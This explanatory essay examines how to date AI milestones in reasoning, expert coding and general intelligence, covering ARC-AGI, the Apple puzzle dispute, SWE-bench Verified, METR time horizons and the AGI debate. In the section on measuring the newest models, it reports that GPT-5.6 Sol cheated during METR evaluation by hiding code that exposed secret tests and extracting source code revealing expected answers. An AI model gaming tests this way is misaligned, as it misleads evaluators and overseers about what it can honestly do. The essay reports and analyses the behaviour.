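Whether o3 crossed the 85% line depends on the budget. With the larger budget it scored above 85%, but the test had only 100 puzzles, so the 95% interval runs from 81% to 94%. With the smaller budget it scored 75.7%, and the interval ends just below 85%. OpenAI could not claim the prize with either run because the prize required an efficient, open-source system. The larger run also exceeded the $10,000 spending limit for the public leaderboard.

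Observers are just as free to choose the human baseline. *H-ARC* (LeGris and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 1,700 people on the public puzzles and estimated an average score of 64.2% on the same 400 that o3 later attempted. For nearly every puzzle, at least one participant found the solution. So o3 beat the average person at either budget but would have lost to a group of people pooling their best answers.

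OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, and OpenAI staff said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data. Still, the training counts as experience under Chollet's definition, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. Nobody outside the company could say how much of the score came from practice with the format.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks but denied that o3 had general intelligence. o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9% of the public set at the larger budget. Chollet also predicted that it might score below 30% on the next version of the test.

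OpenAI never released this system to the public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025, which OpenAI confirmed was a different model, scored 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium. December 2024 is therefore too early a date for the crossing if it requires a system that outsiders can use, even for observers who accept the score.

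### ARC-AGI-2: the same format, made harder

The first set of ARC-AGI puzzles was already becoming less useful as a test by the time of the o3 result. Brute-force enumeration of possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, and the combined answers of many low-cost competition entries reached 81%. ARC Prize concluded that a large share of the tasks revealed little about general intelligence. It also suspected that the public and hidden sets differed in difficulty, which would make scores on them hard to compare.

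The foundation launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used more puzzles in which several rules interact or the right rule depends on context. People could solve all the puzzles. The released version of o3 scored at most 3%. The best entry in that year's competition, which required systems to run offline on limited hardware, scored 24%.

A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams in the same competition had passed 85% on the private puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system had scored 91.25%. These results answer the complaint about o3's cost, since entrants still worked under tight limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described one competitor's system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. In this system, several copies of an open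 language model write and test small programs that each express a possible rule, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

The scores are less clear as evidence of general reasoning. Faisal also mentioned a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It is thousands of times smaller than the leading language models and has no broad knowledge to draw on, yet it did better than the previous year's winner. This suggests that a model can solve a fair share of the puzzles through specialised training. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about the original ARC-AGI-1, which is that a system may produce the right grid without learning a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

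### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The designers responded by abandoning fixed puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, argues that even a carefully built set of static puzzles becomes open to overfitting once developers aim their training data at it. The new version, launched in March 2026, consists of small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but is given no rules or goal. It has to act to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

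This brings the test much closer to Chollet's definition, because the score depends on how many actions the player needs. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and a score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. The median excludes people who gave up, so the standard is somewhat higher than the typical person's performance.

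When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the highest score by a leading model was 0.51%. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%, and the company objected to how the foundation had tested it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers between moves. The official harness kept any notes the model wrote but discarded its reasoning. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

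Other groups went further with their own harnesses. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. They reported 99% on the public games using two Claude models, without changing either model. They reran low-scoring games on a second model and kept the better result, which raises the total. By 29 July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed another self-reported entry, Tycho, at 100% on the public games. Developers could study those games in advance, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones.

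Results on the unpublished games were similar in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserved its reasoning. In one adapter run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, but it acknowledged that Astra had passed human parity on this measure.

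Memory made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score without the adapter. Later models show the same gap.

| Model, late 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

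The foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because every model gets the same minimal interface, and it believes that a truly general system should succeed under those conditions. The adapter is probably fairer for judging whether machines have caught up with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. A person who lost every thought except a few written notes would also play badly. However, outsiders cannot read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so they cannot check what the model retains from move to move.

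### When no easy task is left

ARC Prize did not call Astra generally intelligent either. It pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite endings. It had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

In the o3 announcement, Chollet stated that general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". The rule makes sense because a person who can learn one simple game can usually learn another, so if a machine fails at something nearly everyone finds easy, its successes elsewhere may depend on preparation. The rule also makes it pointless to train for one particular test, because the next test will be different.

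The objection to this rule is that the date can always move later, because nobody can rule out a task that is easy for people but hard for machines. Test designers look for such tasks on purpose, and if they find none this year, they may find one next year. A machine that works differently from a human brain will probably always have some weaknesses, just as people have weaknesses that a pocket calculator lacks. Under this rule, a system could run laboratories and still fall short because it misjudged a picture that a child would understand.

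Chollet's record on this is better than the Winograd designers'. ARC Prize said repeatedly during 2024, before the o3 result, that its test was not final proof of general intelligence. But the foundation's report that December called generalisation to new tasks "the essence of intelligence" and described the benchmark as a way to measure it, so readers could understandably have expected a high score to settle more than it did.

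Faisal reported that the next version, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. These tasks will fit Chollet's rule if they require only small inventions that almost anyone can manage, but if most people fail them too, the foundation will have moved to a different and higher threshold.

A limit on the search would make the rule usable. For example, independent designers might get six months and a fixed budget to find tasks that nine in ten adults solve and the best model doesn't. If they found none, the threshold would count as crossed on the date the search ended. This would not prove that no such task exists, but it would give forecasters and sceptics a criterion that could be met.

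### Apple's puzzles and the limits of a failed test

In June 2025 researchers at Apple started an argument about what a failure proves, after earlier disputes over what a success proves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It used four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise one step at a time and whose every move a simulator could check.

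One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of moderate size, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse. The researchers saw this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

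The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began partly as a joke and credited the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen argued that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer, because the models had to print every move and long solutions exceeded their output limits. When he asked for a short program that would generate the moves, several models handled 15 discs, a size at which the Apple team had recorded complete failure.

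Lawsen also objected that the Apple team had included unsolvable cases of another puzzle and counted the models' answers to them as failures. In this puzzle, the player must ferry pairs of people across a river without leaving anyone with someone else's partner unless their own is present. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs.

The second objection is decisive for those cases, but the first, about output length, is probably not the whole explanation. The Apple tests had a limit of 64,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. If a move takes about ten tokens, that is enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc solution but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc one. The models' reasoning used some of the allowance, but they were already failing at about ten discs.

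*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated both experiments, with mixed results. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when allowed to solve it a few steps at a time, but they solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the unsolvable cases were removed. The Apple team had good evidence that the models of early 2025 made mistakes in long, repetitive procedures, but much weaker evidence that the models could not reason. The team also reported no human baseline, and many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

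### Dates for general reasoning

After the mathematical results of 2026, a sceptic can no longer reasonably say that language models only retrieve and apply what they have memorised, as Chollet held of the models before o3. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In September OpenAI's models settled the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids under an outside force, and in November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. No model could have retrieved these proofs from its training data, because nobody had written them.

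Someone who accepts what the Winograd designers claimed in 2012 would date general reasoning to 2019. Kocijan and colleagues would reject that date, but in 2022 they offered no other. If general reasoning means solving new kinds of puzzle at any cost, the best date is December 2024, when o3 scored above 85% on ARC-AGI. That moves to December 2026 if the system must also be cheap, open and able to pass the harder version of the test. If general reasoning means learning an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person does, the date could be September 2026 for people who accept the provider adapter, but there is no date yet for those who insist on the standard harness.

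Mathematicians might well choose July 2026 or earlier, on the grounds that proving an open conjecture is reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word. Chollet's criterion still gives no date, and the proofs do not contradict it, because it concerns only the easiest tasks that machines fail. According to Faisal, ARC Prize takes the proofs to show that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. That does not settle how efficiently AI learns or whether it can find the problems itself.

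GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how far apart the two standards can be. In the same month that OpenAI cited the model's proof of the conjecture, its official score was below 8% on games that ordinary volunteers had finished. Better settings tripled its results, but even three times that score is less than a quarter of the human mark.

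## Expert coding: benchmarks, contests and working programmers

Four kinds of evidence give different dates for when AI became an expert programmer, even though a computer can run a program and check the result. In contests, an AI system beat the best student team in September 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, the most widely quoted coding benchmark, the top score passed 80% in November 2025, three months before OpenAI stopped using the test. METR's time-horizon estimates passed a full working day in February 2026. Among working programmers, AI tools slowed experts down in early 2025 and had probably begun to help them by early 2026, but the experiment that should have shown this did not produce a reliable result.

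### Two contests in 2025

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading contest for university students. Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a program counts as correct only if it gives the right output on tests the team can't see. At the September 2025 final, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system solved 11 of the problems on the first try and the hardest one on its ninth submission.

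Two months earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had beaten OpenAI's system at a final in Tokyo held by the Japanese contest company AtCoder. Finalists had ten hours to write a program that guided robots across a grid in as few moves as possible. Nobody knows the best answer to such a problem, so the judges rank programs by how good their answers are. Dębiak finished about 9.5% ahead of OpenAI's system, which came second.

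The two results are compatible because an ICPC program is either right or wrong, while an AtCoder finalist can keep improving a program until the contest ends. The human lead in the second kind of contest was short-lived. In December 2025 an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) from Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular contests of this type against more than 800 people.

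Anyone who equates expert coding with winning contests can therefore date AI's arrival at that level to the second half of 2025. But contest problems come with a complete description and require no knowledge of existing code. Most professionals spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote, often from a vague request.

### SWE-bench Verified and its hidden tests

Researchers created SWE-bench in 2023 to test work of that kind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that a programmer had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it stood before that work, and must write its own change, called a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model never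 sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once a patch solves the problem, while the other checks that the rest of the program still works. A patch counts only if it passes every test.

Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct patches, and some reports were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. When that version launched, GPT-4o scored about 33% at best. Progress had slowed by the second half of 2025, and the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same.

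Nobody had said what score would make a model an expert. The human baseline is 100% in the sense that some programmer solved each problem in the set, but no single person solved them all. OpenAI's reviewers also judged that fewer than one in ten of the problems would take an engineer more than an hour.

OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning the test, and they shift the estimated date in opposite directions. The first is that many of the remaining problems were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function name, `get_annotation`, that the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the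 tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed. If no honest patch could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would be close to perfect. On this evidence, the scores understated the models' ability, so a crossing date based on those scores would be too late.

The second reason is contamination, which makes the date too early. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter that the report doesn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original patches or problem texts.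 Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its identification number. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had risen in six months.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to discredit the test, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored the 80.9%. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and its own model was among the contaminated ones. We can't assume the two errors cancel out, because nobody knows how many passes depended on memorization.

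A patch can also pass every test and still be unwelcome, perhaps because it is hard to read or breaks something the tests don't cover. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed patches by recent AI agents. They would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests. A benchmark score of 80% might then correspond to about 40% by the maintainers' standard. METR adds that better elicitation or human feedback might improve the agents' results. The lower figure describes unsupervised first attempts, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments on a rejected patch and tries again, so it probably understates what the agents could do with a reviewer's help.

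### From success rates to hours

A score of 80% on small repairs doesn't tell anyone how large a job a model can handle. METR's time horizon addresses this by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

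p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p equals one half.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6 and determine the rest of the curve.

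| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

One possible threshold for expert coding is a task of eight hours, a full working day. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) used an eight-hour horizon at a 50% success rate as an example of what very fast progress would have produced by August 2025. Opus 4.6 passed that mark six months later.

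An employer who wants the job done four times out of five would set that date later. At 80% reliability, Opus 4.6's horizon was little more than an hour. For its 80% horizon to reach eight hours with the same β, its 50% horizon would have to be about 82 hours. METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days if it counted only models since 2024. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore delays the eight-hour date by 14 months at the first rate and ten months at the second.

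The estimates are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so its true horizon could be below eight hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected organisations from April 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. It was the first of these models whose whole interval lay above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a best estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes, but its interval extended to just over 12 hours. A company that must act as soon as it can't rule out an eight-hour horizon would therefore choose November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. A company that relies on the best estimate would choose February 2026, and one that waits until the whole interval exceeds eight hours would choose April.

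Cotra, who now works at METR, also offers a simpler check that doesn't depend on the curve. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

Even if a model's horizon were known to be eight hours, that would not mean it could do a programmer's day's work. METR compares its task times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, because the people it pays to do the tasks have never seen the code before. Its tasks are also neater than most real work, with clear goals that software can check. The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had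 mixed results on the rest.

### New tasks, new dates for old models

In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, removed 15 that were confusing or had faulty scoring, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, which changed the estimates for models that had been out for years.

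| Model | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The original and revised estimates give different crossing dates for the same set of models. At a threshold of three hours, the first model to cross was Opus 4.5 in November 2025 under the original estimates, but GPT-5 in August 2025 under the revised ones. At five minutes, the revision makes the crossing later. GPT-4 crossed in March 2023 under the original estimates, but neither version of GPT-4 did under the revised ones.

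METR considers the new suite better, and the new estimates mostly fall within the old intervals. But estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, so growth since 2023 looked faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of the 165 measured with the old suite. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, took this to mean that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and saw it as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be only a few years away.

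METR's estimates also depend on how it analyses the results. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) then tried other reasonable methods. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, below the eight-hour threshold. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspected that most of the difference came from a handful of tasks on which the model did especially well.

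In another test, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Its 50% horizon nevertheless dropped to nine hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there make the whole curve slope more gently and reach 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon.

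The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who failed the tasks would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Because horizons grow so quickly, even a factor of 2.3 moves a crossing date by only about five months, so METR's data are better for dating a threshold than for measuring any one model.

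A tenfold increase in human time does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI, though. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that could do three-minute tasks was already close to doing half-hour ones, so crossing the second threshold after the first represented less progress than the tenfold increase suggests.

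### Why the newest models are harder to measure

METR had begun to run out of difficult tasks by early 2026. It warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, so it could say only that Mythos Preview had reached "at least" 16 hours. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

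Writing longer tasks may not solve the problem. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is hard to divide among several people, but a project of several months usually breaks down into shorter jobs. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most large software projects are made up of pieces that take a week or two, an AI system that can handle those pieces and keep good records might complete projects of almost any size, and its horizon would no longer mean much. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down.

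Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard tools. In one task, the model hid code in a preliminary submission that exposed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may penalise it on tasks it could have done honestly.

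METR published its next update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but did worse on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were improving at this too, and recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends in this kind of work will remain hard to establish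 because people have to judge every attempt.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

From February to June 2025, METR tested more directly whether AI helps experts by timing 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. With AI, the developers took 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

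Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, and the developers' mistaken impressions cast doubt on other people's reports of how much time AI saves them. But there were only 16 developers, and they knew their own code so well that AI had less to contribute. Their familiarity with the code also explains how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models they used, could have a time horizon of about an hour without saving them time. METR measures the horizon against people who have never seen the code, and a developer with years of experience on a project may finish the same task much faster.

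METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 but concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). This probably biased the estimated speedup downwards. Suppose AI would halve the time a developer needs for five of ten tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the other five, to avoid the risk of doing the first five by hand, the trial will show that AI has no effect.

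Some readers took the new results to show an 18% gain in speed. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post on the update, objects that METR made no such claim, and the interval around that figure did include zero. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much, in a passage quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Developers' refusals to work without AI are also some evidence, since people rarely turn down paid work to keep a tool they find useless. However, developers in the first trial liked their tools even though the tools slowed them down.

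Helping an expert is an easier threshold than replacing one, and the evidence for replacement was still poor at the end of 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's time-horizon trend with data from inside two AI companies. The extrapolation gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that Naam derived from OpenAI's data and 177 times the figure of about nine minutes from Google's.

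The gap is probably real, but those ratios exaggerate it. If one real task in five fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a missing password or an unclear request, every model's 80% horizon will be negligible. A 50% threshold is less sensitive to such failures. OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is still well short of a 50% success rate on tasks that take a full day.

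### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, by September 2025 at the latest, and essentially all of it within a year. He said at the time that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions.

Critics understood the forecast to be about programming in general, and by that standard it failed. In October 2025 Amodei said that it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. If one accepts Anthropic's count, the forecast got the date roughly right but overestimated how widely it would apply. Whether and when it came true for the whole industry is harder to establish, because most new code is private and companies measure AI's share differently. Some count every line a programmer accepts from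 an automatic suggestion, while others count only code that reaches the finished product.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced, because AI increases the total amount of code. METR's *Notes* cite a report from Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If AI wrote 90% of that, the remaining 10% would still be 80% as much code as people wrote before. Based on the eightfold increase, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that AI agents had plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic could get done. That would be a large gain, but far smaller than a reader might infer from the 90% figure.

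Amodei has also distinguished the two measures. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the share of lines written by AI was a weak criterion, and a long way from AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish. Google's figures show the difference. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

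## Artificial general intelligence: has it already arrived?

People have dated the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to 2023, to early 2026 and to September 2026, while other researchers hold that it has not arrived. They disagree partly about what AI systems can do, but more about what a system would have to do to count as generally intelligent, because the term never had a set threshold. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997. It spread in the 2000s as a name for systems that could learn and act in many fields, unlike a program that only plays chess.

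### The argument from breadth

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They argued that later models would be better, but that the existing ones were already general.

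Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used "generality" to mean breadth. A narrow system does only the particular tasks that engineers trained it to do. A language model can discuss any subject that people have written about online, work in dozens of languages, and switch from summarising a report to writing a program. It can also pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples. They gave this ability special weight because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task that someone can describe.

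They refused to add conditions about how a system works, such as a requirement that it reason with explicit symbols. They argued that passing a well-constructed test is enough to defeat such an objection, and that critics who find a test inadequate should write a better one. This leaves open which tests are well constructed, since the designers of the Winograd test thought theirs was until machines passed it.

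Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded that the models invented citations, made mistakes in simple arithmetic and were not fit to practise law or medicine, even if they passed the exams. But these failures count against their essay only if AGI requires human-level skill as well as breadth.

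Agüera y Arcas has since made clear that he treats breadth and skill separately. In an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he dated AGI to when machines began to have language. By that standard, a pocket calculator is superhuman but too narrow to count. The first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, so AGI arrived before the chatbots of 2023. Most people who use the term expect both breadth and skill.

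### The 2026 comment in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defended a more demanding version of the claim. The four authors, from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they require both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They compare AI with an individual person, so a system need not be perfect or master every subject. It also need not work like a brain or surpass people.

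They do not claim to have found the moment of crossing. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, a human being has general intelligence and a calculator does not. A month earlier, in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan had similarly written that AGI was here, but that nobody would ever know exactly when it had arrived.

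The comment's main argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence if it were true. People judge a student's understanding without looking inside the student's head. If the student solves unfamiliar physics problems, writes a sensible essay and gives good practical advice, general intelligence is the best explanation, although no single answer proves it. Chen and colleagues argue that the same evidence should count equally for a machine.

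The comment sorts this evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make, so it cannot be a condition of general intelligence. The comment placed leading models in the lower two tiers. AI has since reached the superhuman tier in mathematics by proving famous open problems in late 2026.

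However, it matters which system did what, because having one system that proves theorems and another that books flights is not the same as having one that can do both. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model that people were then calling AGI.

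### Objections to the comment

Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not form independent goals and usually act only when given a task, but they deny that intelligence requires this independence. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, replied that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals when its situation changes, and that their comment contains almost no argument against this. His complaint is fair, because the oracle example shows that people would call such a system intelligent, but the dispute is over whether they would call it *generally* intelligent.

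Chen and colleagues answer the objection that AGI requires a body by citing Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They attribute the objection to a bias towards human beings. Another reader, Daniel Story, found this inconsistent, because they define AGI by the tasks that humans can do, some of which involve moving about. Chen and colleagues could reply that movement is not a cognitive task, but then they would need to say which tasks are cognitive.

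On learning, they answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one year. This argument works if intelligence is an ability, but fails under Chollet's definition, which equates intelligence with efficient learning. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, likewise thinks that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet.

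Models also state falsehoods with confidence, and the comment responds that people have false memories and biases too. A reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge runs out, while a model's errors are hard to predict. Unlike the other differences, this one can be measured by comparing how sure a model is with how often it is right.

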